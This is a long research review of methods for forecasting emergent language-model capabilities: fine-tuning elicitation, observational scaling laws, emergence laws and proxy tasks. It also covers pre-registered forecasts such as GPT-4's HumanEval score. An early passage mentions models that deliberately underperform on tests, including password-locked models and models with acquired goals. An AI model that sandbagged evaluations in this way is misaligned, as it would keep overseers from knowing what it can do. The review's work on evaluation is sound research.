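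Rapid improvement after a demonstration is good evidence of a latent ability only if the demonstration doesn't give away the answers to the test, because a model can learn a simple trick from very little information. In Taylor and colleagues' experiments, one demonstration brought most models close to a perfect score at tic-tac-toe. But the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the moves it had seen.

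### Is a fine-tuned score an upper bound?

A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights may not need to know whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it. Anyone with the weights could do the same training, so the score after fine-tuning is a better guide to the risk than the score before it. The difference matters more to a forecaster, because if a model needed thousands of examples to learn a skill, its success doesn't show that pre-training had already produced the ability.

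A low score after fine-tuning can still understate what a model can do. The demonstrations may be poor, or the model may never produce a good answer for reinforcement learning to reward. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning alone doesn't measure what a model could do with better tools. Taylor and colleagues add that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they acquired in training or because they have reasoned about the test. The success of fine-tuning on models built for an experiment is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on what other models can do.

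In its call for proposals, Open Philanthropy asked for reliable upper bounds "within available budgets", and listed whether fine-tuning can reliably correct for poor elicitation as an open question. An upper bound for a given budget is more realistic than an absolute one. A developer can report the best score that testers reached with a stated number of demonstrations and amount of compute. Users with fewer resources probably won't do much better, unless they find a method the testers missed.

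Even this limited bound may hold only for the tasks used in training, since Oak's hidden skill appeared only after training on the task that required it.

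## Can a larger model's abilities be extrapolated from smaller models' scores?

Elicitation only works on a model that already exists, so to forecast what a larger model will be able to do before it is trained, developers have to extend the trend in smaller models' scores. This can work well for tasks that smaller models already complete some of the time. It is much less reliable when they score near zero or near chance, as they did on many of the abilities that later surprised developers.

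### Forecasting in two steps

The obvious method is to plot scores on a task against training compute and extend the curve. Early attempts did this, but the relationship was often noisy, as Lourie and colleagues observed in 2025. Many researchers now go through an intermediate quantity:

1. They predict the intermediate quantity from training compute. It can be the pre-training loss, the loss on the right answers to the task, or a general ability score calculated from several benchmarks.
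2. They predict the task score from the intermediate quantity, often with an S-shaped curve, because accuracy levels off near chance at one end and at or below 100 per cent at the other.

The usual S-shape is the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at $z = 0$. With loss $L$ as the intermediate quantity, the second step could be

$$\text{accuracy} = c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big(k(m-L)\big)$$

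where $c$ is the accuracy of guessing, $m$ is the loss at which a model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and $k$ sets how steep the rise is.

The extra step lets a forecaster put models of different sizes and training lengths on one curve, since models with equal loss tend to score about the same. But a small error in the first step can become a large one in the second. If $c = 0$, $k = 20$ and $m = 2$, a loss of 2.00 gives an accuracy of 50 per cent and a loss of 1.95 gives 73 per cent, so a 2.5 per cent error in the loss shifts the predicted accuracy by 23 points. Lourie and colleagues (2026) add that scaling laws for tasks inherit the tuning problems of scaling laws for loss, and that each further stage of training makes these problems worse.

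### A general ability score from public models

A developer rarely trains more than three to five sizes of a model, which is too few to fit an S-curve reliably. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* avoids this problem by using models that others have already trained. Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, including MMLU, the GSM8K mathematics problems and the HumanEval programming test.

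Ruan and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising many correlated numbers with a few. The first component is the weighted sum of the eight benchmark scores that best separates the models, and each later component is the weighted sum that best captures the remaining differences. The first component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation between models, and the first three together for about 97 per cent. They interpret the first component as general ability because all eight benchmarks had positive weights in it. The second component emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mostly code.

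If $S_m$ is the list of three component scores for model $m$, their method assumes that

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{accuracy}_m \approx \sigma(w \cdot S_m + b)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's training compute. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ belong to the model's family $f$, while $w$ and $b$ belong to the task and are the same for every family. Families can therefore differ in how efficiently they turn compute into general ability, but two models with the same general ability should do equally well on the task, whoever made them.

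Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. Ten times the compute raised it by 0.52 in Meta's Llama 2 family but by only 0.13 in its older OPT family. Some of these lines are based on very few points, though. Llama 2 has three sizes, and three points can fall near a line by chance.

To make the scores easier to read, Ruan and colleagues convert them into the compute that a Llama 2 model would have needed to do equally well. On this scale, the fitted curve for three-digit subtraction is $\sigma(5.50x - 8.92)$, where $x$ is the base-10 logarithm of compute in units of 10^21 FLOP. Accuracy passes 50 per cent at about 4·10^22 FLOP, and rises from 10 to 90 per cent over a sixfold increase in compute. The curve is smooth, but a developer whose next model used ten times the compute could see accuracy rise from below 10 per cent to above 90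 per cent between the two models.

### How well it predicted emergent tasks

For the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted the scores of the other 30. They chose four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The table gives the typical error on those 30 models in percentage points (the square root of the published mean squared error). For comparison, it also gives the error of a curve fitted directly to training compute.

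| Task | Using general ability | Using training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 6 | 11 |
| Questions in Persian | 6 | 14 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 11 | 25 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 10 | 35 |

They also published their curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They report that the predictions held up.

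The same method could predict when chain-of-thought prompting would start to help. The fitted curves for GSM8K imply that it raises accuracy from 2.5 to 3.0 per cent at the equivalent of 10^22 FLOP, and from 18 to 64 per cent at 10^24.

These are good results, but developers face a harder prediction problem before training. To predict a strong model's score on subtraction, the method uses that model's own scores on the standard benchmarks, so someone has to train and test the model first. A developer could instead predict the benchmark scores from compute, but only within a model family that already has several members, and the extra step would add error. Ruan and colleagues say that the method doesn't carry over directly to decisions about pre-training. It is most useful for predicting an untested ability of a finished model, especially when the test is expensive. For example, they predicted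 GPT-4's score on AgentBench, a set of tasks for AI agents, from the model's ordinary benchmark scores and weaker models' results. The typical error was about 1.5 points, though the test set contained only two models.

Wu and Lo also object that methods of this kind usually fit their curves to some models that have already passed the threshold. Ruan and colleagues had this problem with arithmetic. At their usual compute cut-off, so many of the weaker models were nearly perfect that the prediction was trivial, so they lowered the cut-off to a quarter and removed GSM8K from the benchmarks. A compute cut-off still doesn't guarantee that every model below it fails the task, because some model families use compute far more efficiently than others.

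### Why scores near zero fit too many curves

If every available model is still failing, the data may fit curves that lead to completely different forecasts. Suppose that a developer has trained two models, with 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, and wants to know how well one trained with 10^26 would do. Let $x$ be the base-10 logarithm of the compute. These two curves both describe the small models:

| Training compute (FLOP) | $\sigma(2(x-24))$ | $0.3\,\sigma(2(x-23.4))$ |
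|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.25% | 0.24% |
| 10^22 | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| 10^23 | 12% | 9% |
| 10^24 | 50% | 23% |
| 10^25 | 88% | 29% |
| 10^26 | 98% | 30% |

On one curve the large model has almost mastered the task, and on the other it fails more than two thirds of the time. The developer would need over 100,000 answers from the larger of the two models to reliably tell 1.8 per cent from 1.7 per cent.

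The reason is that far below its midpoint, an S-curve is nearly an exponential. For a curve with ceiling $h$, steepness $k$ and midpoint $m$,

$$h\,\sigma\big(k(x-m)\big) \approx \big(h\,e^{-km}\big)\,e^{kx}$$

The small models' scores determine $k$ and the product in brackets, but not $h$ and $m$ separately. Halving the ceiling and moving the midpoint slightly to the left leaves the product unchanged. Repeated sampling can measure the early scores more precisely, but the two curves are so close there that separating them without a very large number of samples requires a model trained with more compute. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP would begin to separate them on 1,000 questions.

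Forecasters often assume what level accuracy will eventually approach. In Ruan and colleagues' formula, it approaches 100 per cent on every task, which rules out the lower curve before anyone looks at the data. This assumption is reasonable for subtraction, but it would be wrong for a test with many faulty questions, or for one where most questions need a skill that more of the same training doesn't provide.

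Multiple-choice tests make extrapolation even harder, because guessing hides the early part of the curve. On a four-option test with 1,000 questions, luck alone typically moves the score by 1.4 points, so a real improvement of a quarter of a point would be invisible. The example also assumes that the curve has a known shape, which makes extrapolation easier. If an ability appears only below a certain loss, the early scores contain no trend.

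### Probability that moves between wrong answers

Multiple-choice scores are hard to extrapolate even when models do better than chance. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem to the wrong options. They tested five families of models, with 70 million to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, and followed each question through the calculations that turn a model's probabilities into a score:

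1. The model gives the right answer some probability, out of all the text it could have produced.
2. The tester discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one.
3. The tester marks the question right if the correct option has the highest probability.

At each stage, they measured how closely the result for each question correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions at the first stage. After the rescaling, only 40 per cent of questions had a correlation that high, and marking the answers right or wrong reduced the share further. The other benchmarks followed the same pattern.

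The rescaling makes scores harder to predict because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if three wrong options get 0.2 each, but incorrectly if a single wrong option gets 0.6. The right option's probability can therefore rise steadily with scale while the model's answer changes from right to wrong and back. A forecaster who extrapolates only that probability will miss these changes.

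Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem. A shift in probability between two wrong options changes whether the answer is marked correct only if one of them was close to overtaking the right one, so the effects don't simply cancel. Continuous scoring doesn't solve it either, because a smooth metric can still be hard to predict. The Brier score, which made some jumps disappear in the earlier debate about metrics, followed compute no better than the rescaled probabilities did.

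Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting, for each question, the probability of every wrong option as well as the right one. They found some basis for this, since the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as compute increased. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They did not try to make such forecasts, so it isn't clear how much this would help.

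### Opposite trends behind a flat average

Average scores can also stay flat because opposite trends cancel out. Wu and Lo found that small models may get worse at easy questions with scale while getting better at hard ones. Their forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses this finding and needs only models below the threshold. It sorts the questions into three groups by how well those models did on them, then fits one curve to the easiest group and another to the hardest. It averages the two curves to forecast performance on the whole test, then converts the result into ordinary accuracy.

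Wu and Lo report that the method predicted the rise well on MMLU, BIG-Bench arithmetic and the questions in Persian. They compared it with a single S-curve fitted to average accuracy. While the average is flat, it provides little information for fitting that curve.

A developer would have more trouble using Wu and Lo's method in advance. They identified each threshold by eye, from a graph that included the models beyond it, and then removed those models from the fit. A real forecaster wouldn't know whether the threshold was one model away or ten. The method also fits polynomials, which can turn sharply upwards or downwards just outside the data. Performance on the easy questions starts to recover at roughly the threshold, so the forecast depends on a change of direction that barely shows in the data. Sorting questions by difficulty can still help a developer, because if the average is flat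 only because scores on easy and hard questions are moving in opposite directions, there is reason to expect it to change.

### Trends that depend on the set-up

In a 2025 review, Lourie, Hu and Cho found that scores on only 18 of 46 tasks improved predictably as loss fell. They also found that apparently minor choices can change a trend, such as which text is used to measure loss. Models trained on different collections of text have to be compared by their losses on the same text. The researchers compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama, two large collections of text. On a test of questions about a passage, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when it was measured on a sample of computer code.

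They then looked at ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean trend in the other's. The groups had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend, apparently because their losses were too close together. A forecaster who had only that group's results might have concluded that scale made no difference.

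Lourie and colleagues say that researchers should check for a trend on their own task and with their own set-up before relying on it, and that better techniques may make the fits more reliable. The match between loss and ability that Mayilvahanan and colleagues reported for models trained on the same data held across different architectures and even different ways of splitting text into tokens, which Lourie and colleagues call the perplexity-capability correspondence. This suggests that a developer scaling up a fixed recipe is in a much better position to forecast than an outsider comparing different developers' models, although developers often change the data between models.

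Other researchers have abandoned fixed formulas. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that task performance remains hard to extrapolate even with carefully chosen metrics, and its forecasting model, NeuNeu, uses more information than just compute or loss.

### Following an expert's solution

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that falls between ordinary loss, which covers all kinds of text, and a task score, which covers only the final answer. It records how well a model predicts each token of an expert's written solution to a problem. A model that could never find the solution itself may still predict the right next step when given the earlier ones.

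For each token of the solution, they calculate ten quantities. These include the probability that the model gave to the expert's token, whether that token was among the model's top five choices, and the entropy, which measures how undecided the model was. They average each quantity over the solution as

$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

where $m_t$ is the quantity at token $t$ and $w_t$ is a weight. The eight weighting schemes give more importance to, for example, rare tokens or those where the model was undecided. Together they make 80 proxy metrics, all from a single run over the text. The model writes nothing, so the method is cheap.

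In one experiment, they ranked 18 finished reasoning models from six families on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. They used four of the tests to choose how to combine the metrics, then predicted the ranking on the other two, and repeated this for every possible split. The predicted rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was 0.36 using loss on ordinary web text, 0.54 using the best single metric they could pick in advance, and 0.78 using a combination of three metrics.

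Loss was at a disadvantage here because the models came from different developers, who had used different data and post-training. The result shows that the metrics contain far more information about reasoning than general loss does. But it only ranks existing models, and a developer can't predict how high any of them will score from a correct ranking alone.

A second experiment did use smaller models to forecast the performance of larger ones. Patel and colleagues tried to predict which of 25 collections of training text would produce the best model with 1 billion parameters. Using the predictions of models with only a few million parameters, and about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute, they put more than 85 per cent of pairs of collections in the right order. Doing as well with the small models' test scores would take roughly 10,000 times more compute. This is good evidence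 that small models' predictions become informative before their scores do, although the experiment forecast only average performance on ten fairly easy multiple-choice tests.

The third experiment used a single training run of OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Curves were fitted to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps and used to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The average error over ten multiple-choice tests was 2.4 percentage points with the proxy metrics, compared with 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute.

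Results varied widely around the average. The proxy forecast was the best of the three on only five of the ten tests. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, it was off by 0.3 points, compared with 9.4 for the loss forecast. But on an easier set of school science questions, it was off by 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the loss forecast. Patel and colleagues describe the proxy forecast as comparable even where it lost, which seems too generous for the science questions.

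The 18-fold horizon also applies within one model's training, not from small models to large ones, and the researchers say it is an open question whether the same curves hold across model sizes. They did not extrapolate accuracy on the hard reasoning tests. They showed that the proxy metrics followed smooth curves on those tests, which is promising, but a forecaster would still need to know what value of the metric corresponds to success. They haven't tried the method on agents, which work through long tasks with tools.

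### GPT-4's coding score

Most of these studies tested their methods on results that already existed. A forecast is harder to adjust to fit the outcome if it is recorded beforehand. OpenAI registered one such forecast, of GPT-4's performance on the HumanEval programming test, before training had finished, using only information from before training began.

OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted the formula

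$$-\operatorname{mean}\big[\log(\text{pass rate})\big] = \alpha\,C^{-k}$$

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work, the mean is over a group of problems, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and those for the others were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

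This was an impressive extrapolation over a factor of a thousand, but OpenAI had to choose problems that smaller models solve at least occasionally, because the method uses the logarithm of the pass rate and zero has no logarithm. The method therefore leaves out problems that only a much larger model can solve, which are where an emergent ability would show up.

The average of the logarithms also doesn't determine the ordinary score. Two problems with pass rates of 100 and 1 per cent have the same average logarithm as two with pass rates of 10 per cent each, but the average pass rate is about 50 per cent for the first pair and 10 per cent for the second. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives no predicted score for the whole test, on which GPT-4 got 67 per cent.

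OpenAI also reported that performance on Hindsight Neglect, a task about whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out, had fallen as models grew. GPT-4 reversed this trend, so anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a poor score. OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for more abilities before training future models, and hoped others would do the same.

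### A forecast for early 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made a public forecast with a date attached. They worked with Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and forecast how well the best available AI agents would do by January 2026, whatever their size. They first compared six methods on past results from 38 models. The methods started from either training compute or release date and predicted benchmark scores directly or through an intermediate quantity. One intermediate was the first principal component from Ruan and colleagues' method. The other was Elo, a rating calculated from users' choices between two models' answers. These were the typical errors for the leading models, in percentage points:

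| Starting point | Direct | Through Elo | Through the first principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

An intermediate step usually helped, but going from compute to Elo was the worst method. Release date may have worked well because it reflects better training methods as well as more compute. However, there were few leading models to test on, and some test periods lasted only two months, so these results are weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

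Pimpale and colleagues chose to predict Elo ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from Elo ratings, mainly because both release dates and Elo ratings are public for nearly all leading models. They fitted a straight line to the best models' Elo ratings over time and an S-curve to benchmark scores against Elo. For SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real problems in software projects, they forecast 54 per cent with a simple agent and 87 per cent with the best available tools and prompts. For Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they forecast 55 and 66 per cent respectively.

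The 33-point gap between the two SWE-bench forecasts comes from elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 per cent with the researchers' simple agent and 62 per cent with the best public one. The forecasts also left out reasoning models' growing use of inference compute. Some of the researchers therefore thought the estimates too low, according to a summary with the same title by Apollo Research (2025).

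The higher forecast was close. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a score of 80.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. If no agent had done better by January, the forecast was about six points too high. The lower forecast is harder to check because it applies only to models running in the researchers' own simple agent.

Doubts about the benchmark make even this comparison uncertain. OpenAI released an audit in February 2026 of 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6 per cent of the benchmark, which The Decoder described in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that at least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September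 2026 on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. If no correct solution could pass any of them, an agent that solved every problem properly would score about 84 per cent, less than the 87 per cent forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed a ceiling of 100 per cent. The actual ceiling is unclear because some correct solutions may pass the faulty tests, and a model that memorized a problem during training may produce the exact solution a test requires.

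## Can extra training or substitute tasks reveal an ability early?

When every available model scores at chance, the scores contain no trend to extend. A forecaster can instead train the weak models on the task and measure how much training they need before they can do it. The forecaster can also test them on other tasks that they can already partly do, choosing tasks where good scores tend to accompany the ability in question. Researchers have tried both methods, and mostly got only short advance warning.

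### Moving the threshold by fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuned models rise above chance at a higher pre-training loss, and so at a smaller scale, than prompted ones. More fine-tuning data moves the threshold to still weaker models. They measured how far it moves and worked backwards to predict when prompting alone would start to work:

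1. They took several checkpoints of a small model that scored at chance and recorded each one's pre-training loss.
2. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on all the training examples for the task, and other copies on random fractions of them, often down to a few hundred examples.
3. They tested every copy and fitted one formula to all the scores, giving the most weight to the smallest training sets.
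4. They set the amount of data in the formula to the number of examples in a few-shot prompt, which gave the predicted threshold for prompting.

The formula has two parts:

$$\text{score} = A\,\max\big(E(D)-L,\;0\big)+B \qquad\text{and}\qquad E(D)=k\,(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

Here $L$ is the checkpoint's pre-training loss and $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples. $B$ is the score of a model that can't do the task, and $A$ sets how fast the score rises once the loss is below the threshold $E(D)$. The formula for $E(D)$ is called the "emergence law", and $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are its fitted constants.

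If $k = 0.01$, $\alpha = 2$ and $C = 1.8$, with natural logarithms, the threshold is a loss of 2.53 with 5,000 examples, 2.19 with 500 and 1.83 with five. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.1 could observe the first two thresholds and would have to infer the third.

An optional extra term accounts for trivial things a model learns from fine-tuning, such as which answer is most common. Always giving the most common answer from the training set scores 2.6 per cent on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

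### How accurate the predictions were

The main experiments used the 3, 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA models. Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of the smallest model, then checked it against the two larger models, which passed the thresholds during training. The tests were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. They did 78 fine-tuning runs for MMLU and 189 for CoLA.

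The table gives the thresholds in nats of pre-training loss. The lead is the training compute of the earliest model past the threshold, divided by that of the most heavily trained model needed for a successful forecast.

| Test | Predicted threshold | Actual threshold | 90% interval | Longest lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 1.813–2.003 | 3.9 times |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 1.825–1.869 | 4.3 times |
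| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 1.712–1.804 | 2.3 times |

Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of the actual threshold, and all four were. That margin is fairly generous, because loss in Meta's Llama 2 family fell by 0.1 nats between the models with 13 and 34 billion parameters. A forecast could therefore be wrong about the required size by a factor of about 2.6 and still count as successful. The 90 per cent intervals were also too narrow, since the actual thresholds for MMLU and CoLA lay outside them.

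To find how far ahead the law could forecast, they removed the latest checkpoints one at a time and refitted the law each time. The forecasts got worse suddenly. On CommonsenseQA, removing one checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. On MMLU, the forecast stayed accurate with two checkpoints removed, but removing a third raised the error to 0.664 nats. In both failures the interval excluded the correct value, so a forecaster would have had no warning from it.

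The choice of fine-tuning examples mattered too. Snell and colleagues drew two random samples of each size. The error on CommonsenseQA was 0.035 nats using only one set of samples and 1.557 using only the other. A forecaster could check for this fragility by leaving out some of the data and recomputing the forecast, which is useless if it changes by a whole nat.

### Judging training data and forecasting programming

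Such forecasts could help developers choose between pre-training datasets without training a large model on each. OpenLLaMA has two versions that differ mainly in their training text. Snell and colleagues measured both versions' losses on the same text, C4. Using only 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, they predicted that version 2 would pass the MMLU threshold at a loss of 2.311 and version 1 at 2.254. The actual losses were 2.318 for version 2 and 2.226 for version 1, so they correctly predicted that version 2 would pass at the higher loss.

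This was a single comparison, and a random guess would have had a 50% chance of getting the order right. Passing the threshold at a higher loss also doesn't prove that the data are better. If version 1's training text resembled C4 more closely, its models could reach a low C4 loss with less compute and pass the threshold just as early. In their 2025 review, Lourie, Hu and Cho saw the apparent order of two training collections reverse when they measured loss on different text.

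Others have tested candidate data by adding it late in a training run. Blakeney and colleagues, cited in *Signal and Noise* (2025), used such runs to estimate how good a dataset would be for training from scratch. Snell and colleagues report that giving more weight to specialised text at the end of pre-training can raise scores even on emergent tasks. Adding data late in training takes more computation than fine-tuning but is closer to what the developer will eventually do.

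The other case study was a forecast about APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each solved 0.04 per cent of the problems, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16 per cent. Fine-tuning moved the threshold here too, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to easy tests. The law predicted a few-shot threshold about 0.15 nats below the largest model's loss.

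To convert this into a model size, Snell and colleagues fitted a scaling law to four losses read off a published graph. Assuming Meta kept the same training data, the fit gave about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Another way of estimating the uncertainty gave a wider range of 225 to 830 billion. Lourie and colleagues warned in 2026 that extrapolating loss compounds small errors even where a scaling law exists, and this conversion extrapolates from four models to one more than four times as large as the largest of them.

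Snell and colleagues say they can't verify the forecast. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, falls inside the range, but it isn't a fair test because Meta trained that generation on far more text.

### Do fine-tuned and prompted models follow one curve?

The emergence law assumes that few-shot prompting behaves like fine-tuning on a handful of examples. Nobody can check this directly on the small models, because their thresholds are visible only with hundreds of examples or more. Some evidence also suggests that the two work differently. On MMLU, increasing the number of examples in the prompt from zero to five did not move the threshold, and neither did prefix tuning, which trains a few artificial inputs without changing the weights. But a very restricted form of fine-tuning, which changes the weights only in a simple pattern, moved the threshold about as far as full fine-tuning did.

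Changing the weights therefore seems to matter, though a small change is enough. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning reveals an ability that is already there or speeds up a change inside the model. The emergence law is an observed pattern without an explanation, so it is hard to say where it will stop holding.

Independent evidence supports the basic observation. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) fine-tuned 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from benchmarks other than MMLU, or on about 600,000 mathematics problems. Many older models that had scored at chance then scored well above it. As training on the task increased, the sharp threshold gradually disappeared, and scores became predictable from much smaller models.

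The same study reveals a problem for forecasts of how well models will do when prompted. At equal pre-training compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After all the models received the same fine-tuning, the gap shrank to about half a point on each test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models did better mainly because their developers had already trained them on similar tasks, for instance by including instructions and questions in the pre-training data.

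Fine-tuning a group of older models on the tasks also reproduced the gap, with the fine-tuned models leading the same models without fine-tuning by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Further fine-tuning of both groups cut the lead to 0.6 points.

The few-shot threshold therefore depends on how much task-like material the developer puts into pre-training. If the next model gets more of it, the ability will appear earlier than the emergence law predicts. For a safety forecast, this is more dangerous than predicting the ability too early. Scores after fine-tuning seem steadier and are a better guide to the risk of releasing a model's weights.

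Part of the ability that appears at the MMLU threshold may be skill with the multiple-choice format. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, two other question sets, newer models had no advantage when scored by the probabilities they gave to the possible answers. They did better than older models when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions may therefore move the MMLU threshold partly by teaching models the format.

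### What else has to hold

Using loss as the measure of scale also requires caution. Snell and colleagues found that models of different sizes, trained with the same recipe, scored about the same at equal loss, both with prompting and after fine-tuning. But Patel and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2023) in which models with nearly identical losses had substantially different abilities. Snell and colleagues haven't tested whether their law holds for other architectures or for models trained by distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

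An ability may not have a single threshold even within one training recipe. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes an experiment with small models of several sizes, using ten copies of each size that differed only in their random seeds. Copies of the same size differed in when they learned to repeat a sequence, and at the smallest sizes some never learned. All ten copies learned at sizes of 160 million parameters or more. Repeating a sequence is a much narrower task than MMLU, where differences between questions may average out.

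Fine-tuning also requires examples, which are easy to find for school mathematics but much harder for an ability that no model or person has demonstrated. A developer may not want to create examples of dangerous abilities. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may help less on tasks for agents, which can require many skills at once.

A fourfold lead in compute may not be long enough. If the largest Llama 3.1 model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was, it took more than 40 times the compute of the largest Llama 2. A fourfold lead would have covered a small part of that gap. Snell and colleagues contrast this lead with the thousandfold extrapolation of GPT-4's coding score, which relied on problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve.

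A fourfold lead is more useful within a single training run. A developer who fine-tunes a checkpoint a quarter of the way through might learn that an ability will appear before the end, in time to prepare tests or safeguards. The CommonsenseQA and CoLA results suggest that for some abilities the developer would get this warning only about halfway through.

### Predicting tool use from other tasks

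Proxy-task methods measure abilities that appear earlier than the target ability, instead of fine-tuning the model on the target task. *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a method, and *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied it in detail to tool use, a model's ability to call outside programs to complete a task.

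One study scored 42 existing benchmarks for alignment, which measures whether models that do well on a benchmark are also good at using tools. It used public results from 34 models and compared several correlation measures. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was the most stable. Reasoning and problem-solving tests had the highest alignment scores. The ranking was still rather unstable, because the ten best tests according to one random sample of models typically included only about four or five of the ten best according to another.

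Many of the best-aligned tests were useless early in training because small models fail them too. Zhang and colleagues therefore examined six multiple-choice tests with steadier early scores. They gave each of these a score for consistency, which compares the effect of training data on the result with the effect of chance:

$$c_j=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{data}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

The ratio divides the variance in scores across five small models trained on different collections of text by the variance across three models trained on different random portions of the same collection. A high ratio means that scores depend more on the quality of the data than on luck. Two Chinese reading tests, C3 and CHID, had ratios of 57 and 51, while OCNLI, a test of logical inference in Chinese, had a ratio of only 0.88.

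The ratios are very rough because one group had only five models and the other only three. By the usual statistical standard, a ratio must exceed about 19 to rule out chance, and only the ratios for C3 and CHID did. The models in one group were also trained on 100 billion tokens each and those in the other on 30 billion, which could affect the comparison.

Zhang and colleagues set a minimum for both scores, then gave each remaining test the weight

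$$w_j=\frac{a_j\,f(c_j)}{\sum_i a_i\,f(c_i)}$$

where $a_j$ is its alignment and $f$ squeezes the consistency score into the range from 0 to 1, so that one huge ratio can't dominate. The forecast for a model is the weighted average of its early scores.

### What the proxy tasks predicted

The forecasts compared six training methods, which combined three ways of filtering the data with two schedules for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Zhang and colleagues used all six to train models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters on up to 3.6 trillion tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of tool use and ranked them on two tests, T-Eval and CIBench. The table shows how many of the 15 pairs of training methods the proxy tasks failed to put in the right order. Random guessing would get 7.5 wrong on average.

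| Tokens seen | 1.8B, T-Eval | 1.8B, CIBench | 7B, T-Eval | 7B, CIBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2.4 trillion | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.2 trillion | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.6 trillion | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The best results come from the end of pre-training, when a developer could fine-tune the models and test them directly. The published comparison with other methods also uses these final results, and in it, ranking the models by their loss on held-out text got 6 to 10 pairs wrong, while ranking them by a plain average of the proxy tasks got 5 to 8 wrong.

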